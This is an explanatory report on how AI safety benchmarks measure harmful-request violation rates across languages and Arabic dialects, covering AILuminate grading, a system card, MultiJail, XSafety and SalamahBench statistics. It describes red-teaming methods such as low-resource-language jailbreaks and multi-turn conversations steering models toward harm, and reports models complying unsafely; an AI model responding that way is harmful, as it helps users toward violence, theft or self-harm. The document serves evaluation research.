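AILuminate has far more prompts in each category, but MLCommons summarizes the results as grades from Poor to Excellent. It gives each system an overall grade and one for each of the twelve hazards, its term for harm categories. MLCommons intends the overall grade to help people without technical knowledge decide whether to buy or release a system.

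Every grade except Excellent is relative to a reference. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference combines two of the "accessible" models that perform best on the test. An accessible model has open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The reference rate is the higher of the two models' violation rates, both overall and for each hazard.

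The overall rate is the share of unsafe responses among all 12,000. MLCommons has no rule that a Poor grade for one hazard lowers the overall grade, so each hazard affects the overall grade only through its responses, which are a twelfth of the total. The last column below assumes that the other eleven hazards have no unsafe responses and that the overall reference rate is 2%, which is an invented figure.

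| Overall grade | Overall violation rate | Highest possible rate for one hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less | 1.2% |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate | 12% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | Just under 36% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | Just under 72% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 100% |

A less extreme case shows how a system can combine a Poor grade for one hazard with a high overall grade. Suppose the reference rate is 2% for every hazard, and a model has a violation rate of 7% for privacy and 0.4% for each of the others. Its privacy grade is Poor because 7% is 3.5 times the reference rate. Its overall rate is

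(7% + 11 × 0.4%) ÷ 12 = 0.95%

This is less than half the reference rate, so the overall grade is Very Good. A buyer who looked at the hazard grades would see the problem.

The hazard grades also partly correct for differences in prompt difficulty, because each hazard has its own reference rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reference rate is 10% for specialized advice and 0.5% for child sexual exploitation. A model with rates of 8% and 2% would get a Good grade for advice and a Poor one for child sexual exploitation, although 2% is the lower rate. The grades show where the model is worse than its competitors, but a model with a high violation rate can still get a Good grade if the reference models also fail often.

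The overall grade has no such correction for each hazard. With 1,000 prompts per hazard, the reference in this example gives 100 unsafe responses on advice and 5 on child sexual exploitation, a total of 105. The model gives 80 and 20, a total of 100. It therefore does slightly better than the reference on the two hazards combined, even though it fails four times as often on child sexual exploitation. The overall grade depends most on the hazards where failures are most common, whether or not those hazards are the most serious.

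Comparing systems with a reference also reduces the effect of grading errors. AILuminate's combined grader wrongly flags many safe responses, but it does so for the reference models too, so much of the error cancels when MLCommons divides a system's rate by the reference rate. The remaining uncertainty can still span more than one grade.

MLCommons lists overall English grades for 15 systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. No system received Excellent, four received Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large received Fair on its own and Good with a filter that checks its output, so a grade applies to a particular setup and not to every product that uses the same model.

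MLCommons's page of French results lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that met its criteria but have no grade, because their developers prohibited testing or asked it to leave out the results. MLCommons also warns on the page that a good result doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weaknesses.

### Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1

Developers also publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests run before the model's September release. Anthropic announced a successor in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

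The main safety test of Fable 5.1 used harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic reports the percentage of responses that did not facilitate the requested harm, so the violation rate is 100% minus that figure.

Anthropic tested the model through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, and in its own chatbot, claude.ai. The claude.ai test used the chatbot's system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), and the API test used none. Both tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, such as real-time monitoring.

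| Harmful prompts | Violation rate, API | Violation rate, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 policy areas | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Disordered eating | 4.31% | 0.57% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.70% | 0% |
| Elections (separate set of 300 prompts) | 0.33% | 0% |
| Child safety | 0.10% | 0.02% |

The overall API rate is more than 50 times the rate for child safety. All four specific rates are below the overall API rate, so the areas with the highest rates must be among those without a published figure. A reader who saw only the detailed tables would get too favorable an impression.

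Anthropic doesn't report Fable 5.1's violation rate on illegal substances, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Fable 5.1's overall violation rate on the API was 1.67 percentage points higher than that of Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. Anthropic attributes most of this gap to illegal substances, so that area must contribute more than half of it, or over 0.83 points. If the prompts are split equally among the 16 areas, Fable 5.1's rate on illegal substances must be at least about 13 points higher than Opus 5's (16 × 0.83), and therefore at least about 13%, roughly 2.5 times its overall rate. The true figure could be lower if illegal substances make up more than a sixteenth of the prompts, and the overall rate has a margin of error of 0.73 points.

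This probable weakness partly reflects strict grading. Anthropic found that the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details in harm-reduction advice. In one case, it declined to give a dose for an injection but described how to make injecting safer. Many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use. Anthropic grades this test strictly to catch a wider range of possible failures. This is useful for improving a model but makes the rates hard to compare with those from other tests.

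Anthropic doesn't break down the harmful-request results by language, dialect or type of user. It includes Arabic prompts but doesn't specify the variety of Arabic. If each of the seven languages had an equal share of the prompts, the violation rate in one language could be as high as 37% on the API and 3.3% on claude.ai, given the overall rates.

Changes between models can also differ by topic. On the API, Fable 5.1's violation rate for disordered eating was about twice that of Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model (4.31% against 2.12%), and the margins of error don't easily explain the difference. Anthropic describes the two models' performance on this topic as comparable. That description fits the share of safe responses, which was at least 95% for both models, better than it fits the share of failures.

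Which model has the lower violation rate also depends on the setting. Opus 5 had a lower rate than Fable 5.1 on the API without a system prompt (3.66% against 5.33%) but a higher one on claude.ai (1.46% against 0.47%). If all harmful requests came through these two settings, Fable 5.1 would have the lower average as long as fewer than about 37% came through the API. The claude.ai figures may not apply to a product built on the API, so a company building one should look at the API results and test the model with its own system prompt.

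Failure rates were much higher in longer conversations. In these tests, another Claude model played a user who gradually steered the conversation toward harm, and Fable 5.1 had to respond appropriately throughout. On the API, Fable 5.1 performed broadly like Mythos 5 but did worse on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism.

On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 failed in 40% of conversations on the API (±14 points) and 6% on claude.ai, compared with 0.70% of single prompts. Its API failure rates in conversations were lower for child safety (16%) and elections (10%), but Anthropic warns against comparing the topics because each has its own grading rules.

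## The same requests in different languages

Two 2023 studies that tested the same prompts in different languages persuaded many researchers that safeguards weaken in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Newer tests still find large differences between languages, but the language with the weakest safeguards varies by model, and for some models it is English.

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) translated harmful English requests and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the model's safeguards failed on under 1% of the requests in English and 79% in low-resource languages. The 79% includes every request that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of several languages, so the rate in any single language was lower. The failure rate in high-resource languages was below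 15%, according to a literature review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users weren't trying to get around the safeguards. It also found that ChatGPT did notably worse on weapons in Bengali and on substance abuse in Thai than on the same topics in other languages.

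Both studies tested models that are now obsolete, but later work mostly agreed with them. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025 and concluded, citing nine studies, that models are typically safer in English. However, only 8% of datasets include a language with almost no digital presence, while about 90% include at least one of the best-resourced languages. The reviewers also counted regional varieties of a language as one language, because some studies don't say which variety they tested.

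*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), a review of nearly 300 papers, found that even languages with plenty of text get little attention.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on MultiJail, the prompt set from Deng and colleagues' study. It has 315 requests, each written in English, Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Zhang's team ran 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt in every language ten times, which produced 1.9 million responses.

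Most of the 16 were small, fast models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, so the results may not apply to the developers' strongest models. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. On a sample of 300, its safe-or-unsafe labels matched one human grader's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

A violation rate doesn't reveal why a model failed. The model may be weak, the request may be difficult in any language, or something may go wrong with one request in one language. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Their formula for the probability of a safe response is

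P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, 3 becomes about 95% and −3 becomes about 5%.

| Symbol | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model robustness | How safely the model responds in general |
| δ | Model's language adjustment | How much more or less robust this model is in this language than in English |
| β | Prompt hardness | How readily the prompt leads to unsafe responses in English |
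| γ | Language difficulty | How much harder the language makes every prompt for every model |
| τ | Prompt-specific language gap | How much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict |
| α | Discrimination | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a robustness of 2 and a prompt has a hardness of −1 and a discrimination of 1. In English, the chance of a safe response is σ(3), or 95.3%, which leaves a 4.7% chance of an unsafe one. If the model is slightly weaker in Swahili (δ = −0.3) and the language is slightly harder (γ = 0.2), the chance of an unsafe response rises to 7.6%. If this prompt also has a language gap of 2 (τ = 2), it rises to 38%.

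In the real data, the median size of the gap was 0.46, and average discrimination was 2.72. For a prompt with that discrimination, a gap of 0.46 multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by about 3.5.

γ and τ are hard to tell apart. If every prompt leads to more failures in Swahili, the language could be difficult in general, or each prompt could have its own gap. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues assume that the gaps are nearly zero for the 40 prompts whose results vary least across languages, and that most other gaps are small.

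They tested this method on simulated data. When half of the prompts had gaps, all in the same direction, 60% of the 40 chosen prompts had gaps, which is worse than choosing at random. In simulations that resembled the real data, the share was at most 27%. The results also depend somewhat on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with another language, two lists of the 100 largest gaps typically shared about 55 entries. The estimated gaps are therefore less certain than the violation rates, which don't require these assumptions.

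### Models that fail most in English

Violation rates across all ten languages ranged from 2.3% for one configuration of Claude 3 Haiku to 28.1% for one of Grok 4.1 Fast. English had the highest violation rate for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. GPT models often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from the earlier studies.

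Configurations of the same model behave alike, so the count of 22 out of 61 overstates the independent evidence. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, English was the worst language for 6 of 16 models.

English also had the highest violation rate across all configurations combined. This is weak evidence about models in general, because the result depends on which models were tested. Grok made up 16 of the 61 configurations and had a violation rate of 22.0% in English, so it alone added about 5.8 percentage points to the combined English rate. A different language might have had the highest rate in a sample with fewer Grok models.

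The researchers repeated the test on 53 of the configurations with 3,080 prompts from XSafety, another multilingual set. English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok configurations among them. A model's worst language can therefore change with the prompts, even when the number of models that do worst in English stays the same.

Nobody has explained why some models do worse in English. One possibility is that the MultiJail requests, which people wrote in English, lose some of their force in translation. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the pattern also appeared in XSafety, which used a different translation method. But both sets rely on translation, so a better test would use requests that native speakers wrote from scratch.

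### Whether the models understood the requests

A model can also appear safe in a language because it doesn't understand the question. If it replies to a request about weapons by asking for a translation, a grader may count the response as safe. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this only in the Grok models, and checked for it there.

They had GPT-4.1 mini label each response as genuine or as a failure to understand. A response counted as a failure if the model couldn't read the language, asked for a translation, replied in an unrelated language or wrote something unconnected to the topic. They then removed the failures, along with the responses that xAI's system had blocked, and recalculated the violation rates. The table covers 50,400 Grok responses in each language.

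| Language | Failures to understand | Original violation rate | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 288 | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 2,040 | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 907 | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 330 | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The correction added less than 1 percentage point in every language, and the English rate stayed 6 to 10 points above the others. Some of the labels are probably wrong, since Grok is unlikely to have misunderstood 288 prompts in English. The researchers also read 300 pairs of responses from configurations that did worst in English, and found that the English responses complied in detail while those in low-resource languages were short refusals.

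The check counts every refusal as genuine, so a model that recognized one alarming word in a Javanese sentence and refused without understanding the rest would pass. The researchers also didn't run the check on the DeepSeek and Claude configurations that did worst in English.

Poor comprehension matters more for weaker models and for languages with less data. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 refused many English prompts but never refused one in Yoruba. The study found that a low rate of harmful responses often reflected poor comprehension, and it recommends publishing comprehension rates next to safety results. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood all three languages well and had a low rate of harmful responses in each, so a model can understand a language well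 and still respond safely in it.

The correction can be large when comprehension is poor. Suppose a model gets 100 harmful prompts, does not understand 60 of them and responds unsafely to 20 of the other 40. Its violation rate is 20%, but it responds unsafely to half of the prompts it understands. If its successor understood all 100 prompts and still responded unsafely to half, the violation rate would rise to 50%, even though the rate among understood prompts would be unchanged.

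Refusal rates can make a model look less safe than it is, because a confused reply counts as a non-refusal. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 harmful prompts. It refused about 90% of the time in English and 35% to 55% in West African languages. Some of that drop could come from confusion rather than compliance, and 14 prompts are too few to support a precise rate for any language.

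### Where the language gaps are largest

Many models did worst in English, but problems with specific prompts were more common in low-resource languages. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, 17% to 27% were harder.

Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often giving a safe response to a prompt on one attempt and an unsafe response on another. If a prompt leads to an unsafe response one time in five, trying it once will miss the problem 80% of the time, while trying it ten times will miss it about 11% of the time. Testing each prompt only once therefore gives noisier results in low-resource languages, where testers tend to have the fewest prompts.

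Zhang and colleagues looked at which types of harm appeared among the 100 largest gaps, each for one prompt in one language. They concluded that the gaps cluster in physical harms, such as theft and weapons, more than in abstract ones, such as discrimination. The table shows some of the 18 categories, and a prompt can belong to more than one category.

| Harm category | Violation rate, all languages | Entries in the top 100 | Average gap of those entries |
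|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 9.4% | 18 | 4.02 |
| Child abuse | 13.5% | 2 | 3.90 |
| Fraud and deception | 8.4% | 10 | 2.78 |
| Weapons | 11.0% | 16 | 2.70 |
| Violence and incitement | 7.3% | 23 | 2.44 |
| Requests for personal information | 2.2% | 9 | 2.26 |
| Discrimination and injustice | 6.7% | 9 | 2.17 |
| Self-harm | 5.4% | 3 | 1.93 |

Theft ranks first largely because of one prompt, which asks how to hot-wire a car. It accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. Without those seven entries, the average for theft falls from 4.02 to about 2.1, roughly the same as for discrimination. A native speaker found that the Bengali version asks how to warm a car, so in at least one language the gap reflects a mistranslation. The evidence is better for weapons, which has 16 entries and doesn't depend on the car prompt.

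Requests for personal information had the lowest violation rate of any category in MultiJail, but the privacy category, which also covered impersonation, had the highest in Contreras's tests.

Translation errors explain little of the overall variation in the language gaps. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.10 between the gaps and four automatic measures of translation quality, so quality explains about 1% of the variation. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 translations, and their ratings correlated even more weakly with the gaps.

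But translation errors matter a great deal for a few prompts. The native speakers found noticeable problems in 106 of the 945 translations, or 11%, and rated 40 of those as poor or unintelligible. Six of those 40 were among the 50 prompts with the most extreme gaps, compared with about two expected by chance.

Some large gaps remained even when the translation was perfect. Native speakers judged that 12 of 30 such prompts didn't carry over culturally. Some mentioned American institutions, such as the FBI, and others seemed less threatening or less specific in the other language. Because the sample was small, Zhang and colleagues claim only that cultural differences are a plausible cause of some gaps.

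Language and harm category together explained only 8% of the variation in the gaps. The rest was specific to individual prompts, and most of it was not random noise, because the two halves of the data gave similar estimates. Even a table with a cell for every language and type of harm would miss many of these problems. Developers who want to fix them need to look at individual prompts.

### Why one shared factor allows very different failure rates

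Zhang and colleagues also used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that explain why results vary together. In MultiJail, they found one dominant factor, which accounted for 7.4 times as much variation as the second. They had decided in advance that a ratio above 3 would justify using one robustness score per model. A model that did well on one type of harm generally did well on the others.

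A breakdown by category is still needed, because the factor describes differences between models, while a category's violation rate also depends on how hard its prompts are. If the same students do best in every subject at a school, one factor explains most of the differences between students, but the average mark could still be 90% in history and 40% in physics.

The formula above can produce the same pattern. In this invented example, three models differ only in general robustness, and two categories differ only in hardness.

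| | Robustness | Violation rate, easier category | Violation rate, harder category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 4.7% | 50% |
| Model B | 2 | 1.8% | 27% |
| Model C | 3 | 0.7% | 12% |

One factor explains every difference between the models, and they rank in the same order in both categories. Yet each model fails more than ten times as often in the harder category. Someone who knew only that model C was the safest might not expect it to fail on 12% of the requests in that category.

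Real models fit this pattern only loosely. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of categories by difficulty was moderately similar across configurations, with a score of 0.46 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. In XSafety, the first factor was only 3.3 times as large as the second, barely above their threshold. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors across eight benchmarks, probably because their tests also covered topics such as truthfulness. A single robustness score summarizes MultiJail results reasonably well, but it may not describe safety more generally.

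The shared factor could help developers decide which prompts to test first in a new language. When the researchers hid all the results for one language, their formula could still predict many of them from the other nine. It gave a randomly chosen safe response a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers would still need to run the tests, because the prediction can't include prompt-specific gaps that nobody has measured in the new language.

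### Counting only requests that were safe in English

The October study *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Of the requests that a model handled safely in English, the average share that led to unsafe responses in another language ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model.

The failures were concentrated in some language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across models. Welo Data's earlier account (2026) of a test of ten models in 79 languages reported the largest increases in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families of African languages. Welo Data sells multilingual training data, so it benefits when safety in these languages looks poor. Migone warns that the families with the most failures also tended to have garbled translations, so it is hard to tell how much the languages themselves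 matter. Differences between models in this pattern remained after every correction Migone tried.

Migone's measure is useful for finding requests that need attention, but it can't show whether a model is safer in English overall because it leaves out requests that were unsafe in English and safe in the other language. The table shows a hypothetical model's responses to 1,000 requests.

| | Safe in the other language | Unsafe in the other language | Total |
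|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Unsafe in English | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 requests with safe English responses, 80 got unsafe responses in the other language, a rate of 10%. Yet the model's overall violation rate is higher in English (20%) than in the other language (15%). Grok could therefore have a high rate on Migone's measure even though English is its worst language in MultiJail. Chance also adds to the rate, because some responses would change from safe to unsafe even if a tester made the same request twice in English. The rate for repeated English prompts would therefore be a good baseline.

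The measure also makes models harder to compare. Migone calculated it in three ways that should give the same answer, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though their responses were the same. One likely reason is that each model is judged only on the requests it handled safely in English, and these differ between models. Suppose models A and B behave identically in Swahili, failing on 10% of 600 easy requests and 40% of 400 hard ones. If A handles all 1,000 safely in English, its rate is 22%. If B handles only the easy ones safely in English, its rate is 10%. B looks better only because its English failures removed the hard requests from the calculation.

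Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. When they ranked the 61 configurations by estimated robustness instead of overall violation rate, 43% moved at least ten places. A model's exact position in a multilingual ranking therefore means little unless it holds under several reasonable methods.

### Two smaller comparisons with English

The older pattern still appears in some tests. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) sent HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, in English and five other languages. Gaikwad left out the copyright requests because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba. That left 50 standard requests and 25 contextual ones, which include additional text.

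| Language | Unsafe, standard (of 50) | Unsafe, contextual (of 25) | Total (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Swahili | 4% (2) | 24% (6) | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The model gave 35 unsafe responses to the 375 prompts in other languages, a rate of 9.3%. This average hides the difference between standard requests, where the rate was 4.4%, and contextual ones, where it was 19.2%.

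Gaikwad's statistical test treats the 375 prompts as independent, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages. The 35 failures could come from as few as ten requests. Even so, the gap between Swahili and English is unlikely to be due to chance. Eight requests failed in Swahili but not in English, and none did the reverse. If failures were equally likely in either language, the probability that all eight would be in Swahili would be 1 in 256.

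An automatic grader labeled all the responses, and nobody checked the Yoruba ones. Such graders can be less reliable in some languages, as they were in a ten-language government test described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Gaikwad suggests that better safety training may explain why the rate was lower than the 79% for GPT-4 in 2023. But the two studies used different models and requests, and the earlier one counted a request as successful if it worked in any of several languages, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress.

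Differences also occur in languages with plenty of training text. In July 2026, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, published an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in Persian and English. As Israel National News reported, the researchers collected 800 responses to eight prompts in March, during the war in Iran. Every chatbot rejected antisemitic claims more consistently in English. For example, nearly all of Gemini's English responses said that Iran's government spreads antisemitism, while its Persian responses rarely did.

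Some of the ADL's findings concern quality more than safety, and none are violation rates. For example, ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian, which makes the Persian responses harder to check but not necessarily harmful. The 800 responses come from only eight questions, with about 12 responses per question for each chatbot in each language. They are good evidence of how the chatbots handled those questions but weaker evidence of how they handle Persian in general.

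On political topics, chatbots can also fail more often in English than in some other major languages. According to the Social Science Research Council, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, audited how chatbots handle false claims in the news. The failure rate was 43% in English, higher than in French (34%) or Italian (39%) but lower than in Chinese (51%) or Russian (55%). NewsGuard attributes the Russian and Chinese results to state-controlled and low-quality sources, a problem that has little to do with how much text exists in a language.

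### Choosing a model for one language

A buyer who has only English results can't assume that the safest model in English will also be the safest in other languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared how well models and safety filters classify harmful content in English and African languages. Those that did better in English often had larger gaps between their English and African-language scores. This is partly arithmetic, because a higher English score widens the gap even if the African-language score stays the same. But the larger gaps also mean that some of the advantage seen in English disappears in African languages.

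An average over many languages has the same weakness. Neuwinger and colleagues tested their eight open-weight models in English and other languages. The table gives violation rates for three of the models in five of the languages.

| Language | Olmo 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian | 24.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Amharic | 2.8% | 9.4% | 17.2% |
| Arabic | 17.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
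| Bengali | 15.5% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Chinese | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Average of the five | 12.2% | 4.3% | 3.9% |

Apertus 1.5 has the lowest average failure rate but the highest rate in Amharic, about six times Olmo's. Llama's rate is 13% on the original English requests, higher than in any of these five languages. Grouping languages by how much text is available in them wouldn't solve the problem, because Olmo does much better in Amharic than in Bengali, while Apertus 1.5 does much worse.

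A company choosing a model for Amharic speakers would need the Amharic results, but even those might be misleading. Olmo's 2.8% could mean that the model handles harmful requests well in Amharic, or that it barely understands them. The company could find out which by asking Amharic speakers to read a sample of the model's responses to both harmful and ordinary requests.

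## Dialects and types of harm tested together

A safety test can be in a user's language but not in the variety they write. Arabic speakers read and write Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) in formal settings, but they use regional varieties in everyday life and are likely to write to a chatbot in their own. Someone in Casablanca might make a request in Moroccan Arabic that safety tests include only in MSA. The Arabic prompts in XSafety are all in MSA, and other Arabic test sets mix several varieties without labeling them. A low violation rate in MSA therefore doesn't show how safe a model is in the varieties its users write.

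A difference between MSA and a dialect could also affect every type of harm or only one or two. Abdelnasser and colleagues designed SalamahBench to distinguish these cases. It includes each request in six varieties of Arabic and assigns it to a harm category, so testers can compare responses to the same requests across varieties within one category.

### Building the paired prompts

The researchers collected harmful prompts from nine existing datasets and added 100 about defamation, which the datasets barely covered. They put all the prompts into Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Two AI models screened them, and then people resolved disagreements, removed prompts unlikely to lead to harm and checked the categories. Of 10,754 candidates, 8,270 remained.

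The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to translate every MSA prompt into Egyptian, Lebanese, Moroccan, Saudi and Syrian Arabic, then to review and revise its own drafts. It initially refused 157 translations, so they retried these and switched to another model where necessary, which left two unresolved. Leaving out the refused prompts would have removed some of the most harmful requests and could have made the tested models look safer than they are.

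The eleven named harm categories range from 106 prompts (child sexual exploitation) to 1,046 (hate). Another 3,503 prompts, or 42%, fit none of them and count only in the pooled average. The SalamahBench rates below include "controversial" responses as unsafe. Except in one comparison of graders, these rates come from Qwen3Guard, the automatic grader that agreed most closely with people.

### Two measures of change

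Dialect Shift (DS) is the change in a model's category-balanced average between MSA and a dialect. If M is the average over the eleven named categories,

DS = M(dialect) − M(MSA)

A positive shift means that the model fails more often in the dialect. Because every category has the same weight, DS is also the mean of the eleven categories' changes, so a large rise in one category can cancel falls in several others. Category-Specific Dialect Deviation (CSDD) shows which categories depart from the mean. If p is the violation rate in one category,

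CSDD = [p(dialect) − p(MSA)] − DS

ALLaM 2 gave unsafe responses to 38 of the 166 intellectual property prompts in Modern Standard Arabic (22.9%) and 67 in Moroccan Arabic (40.4%). This category covers requests such as one for the full text of a copyrighted book. The model's category-balanced average was only slightly higher in Moroccan Arabic, at 8.3% compared with 7.4% in Modern Standard Arabic.

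Change in the category = 40.4 − 22.9 = 17.5 points

DS = 8.3 − 7.4 = 0.9 points

CSDD = 17.5 − 0.9 = 16.6 points

The rate for intellectual property therefore rose by 16.6 percentage points more than the average category's rate did.

CSDD is a relative measure, so it can be misleading without the violation rates. For Karnak 1, another Arabic-centered model, the violation rate for hate was 7.2% in MSA and 7.8% in Lebanese Arabic. The CSDD is −4.4 points because Karnak's average rate rose by 5.1 points. Someone who saw only the CSDD might think Karnak handled hate better in Lebanese Arabic. The eleven deviations always add up to zero, so some will usually be negative even when every category gets worse.

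### Intellectual property requests to Qwen 3.8 27B

Qwen 3.8 27B, a multilingual open-weight model from Alibaba, had the lowest pooled average of the four models that Abdelnasser and colleagues tested in all six varieties. A buyer who saw only its overall rates would probably consider it fairly safe in each variety.

| Qwen 3.8 27B | Violation rate, MSA | Violation rate, five dialects |
|---|---|---|
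| Pooled average | 1.4% | 2.5% to 3.6% |
| Category-balanced average | 1.3% | 3.4% to 5.9% |
| Intellectual property | 3.0% | 17.5% to 33.1% |

There were 166 prompts on intellectual property, so these percentages correspond to five unsafe responses in MSA and between 29 and 55 in the dialects. The increase is far too large to be due to chance in any of the five dialects. In the worst dialect, Qwen gave unsafe responses to a third of these requests, about 11 times its rate in MSA.

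The pooled average hardly reflects this because the category contains only 2.0% of the prompts (166 ÷ 8,270). The 55 unsafe responses add 0.67 percentage points to the average (55 ÷ 8,270). If Qwen had failed on all 166 prompts, the category would have added only 2 points.

The published figures imply that the violation rate for intellectual property rose by an average of about 22 or 23 points across the five dialects. Although the category made up only 2% of the prompts, this rise accounts for about a third of the 1.4-point average increase in the pooled rate.

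The category-balanced average gives intellectual property a weight of one eleventh (9.1%), about 4.5 times its weight in the pooled average. This makes the problem easier to notice, and intellectual property accounts for at least half of the category-balanced average's average increase. But a reader who saw that average rise from 1.3% to 5.9% still wouldn't know that one category was at or near 33%.

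The other categories didn't all follow the same pattern. Qwen's violation rate for defamation rose from 1.7% in MSA (two unsafe responses) to 12.1% in Moroccan Arabic (14). For privacy, the rate stayed between 0.2% and 0.5% in all six varieties. A single warning that Qwen is less safe in dialect would exaggerate the problem for privacy and greatly understate it for intellectual property.

The size and direction of the overall change also depend on the grader. With Llama Guard 4, Meta's safeguard model, Qwen's violation rate rose from 0.3% in MSA to 3.0% in Moroccan Arabic. With PolyGuard, another safeguard model, it fell from 1.0% to 0.5%. PolyGuard's result deserves less weight because, in a separate check, it missed most of the responses that people judged unsafe. That check covered the three Arabic-centered models but not Qwen, so it doesn't directly confirm Qwen's rates.

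### Telling a real change from chance

Pairing the prompts allows a more sensitive test than comparing two percentages. The table below shows ALLaM's responses to the 166 intellectual property prompts in MSA and Moroccan Arabic.

| | Safe in Moroccan Arabic | Unsafe in Moroccan Arabic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in MSA | 86 | 42 | 128 |
| Unsafe in MSA | 13 | 25 | 38 |
| Total | 99 | 67 | 166 |

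McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 55 prompts whose outcome changed between the two varieties, because the 111 with the same outcome in both provide no evidence about which is worse. If the dialect made no difference, each of the 55 would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 42 to 13 would be about 1 in 9,000. Researchers usually treat a probability below 0.05, called the p-value, as evidence of a real difference.

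Fanar 2's results for the same category show the benefit of pairing. Its violation rate was 30.1% in MSA and 42.2% in Saudi Arabic. A test that treats the two sets of responses as unrelated gives a p-value of about 0.02. The paired test gives about 0.006, because 34 prompts drew an unsafe response only in Saudi Arabic, compared with 14 only in MSA.

A paired test has little power when few outcomes change. If only five change and all get worse, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Six changes in the same direction give 0.031. Abdelnasser and colleagues therefore don't interpret any cell with fewer than six changed outcomes, however large the difference in percentages.

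ALLaM's rate for suicide and self-harm, for example, doubled from 3.6% in MSA to 7.3% in Syrian Arabic. Of the category's 110 prompts, four became unsafe and none became safe, which gives a p-value of 0.125. The usual margin of error for the CSDD wrongly appears to rule out zero here. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results, and since no prompt in those results became safe, no sample could contain one that did.

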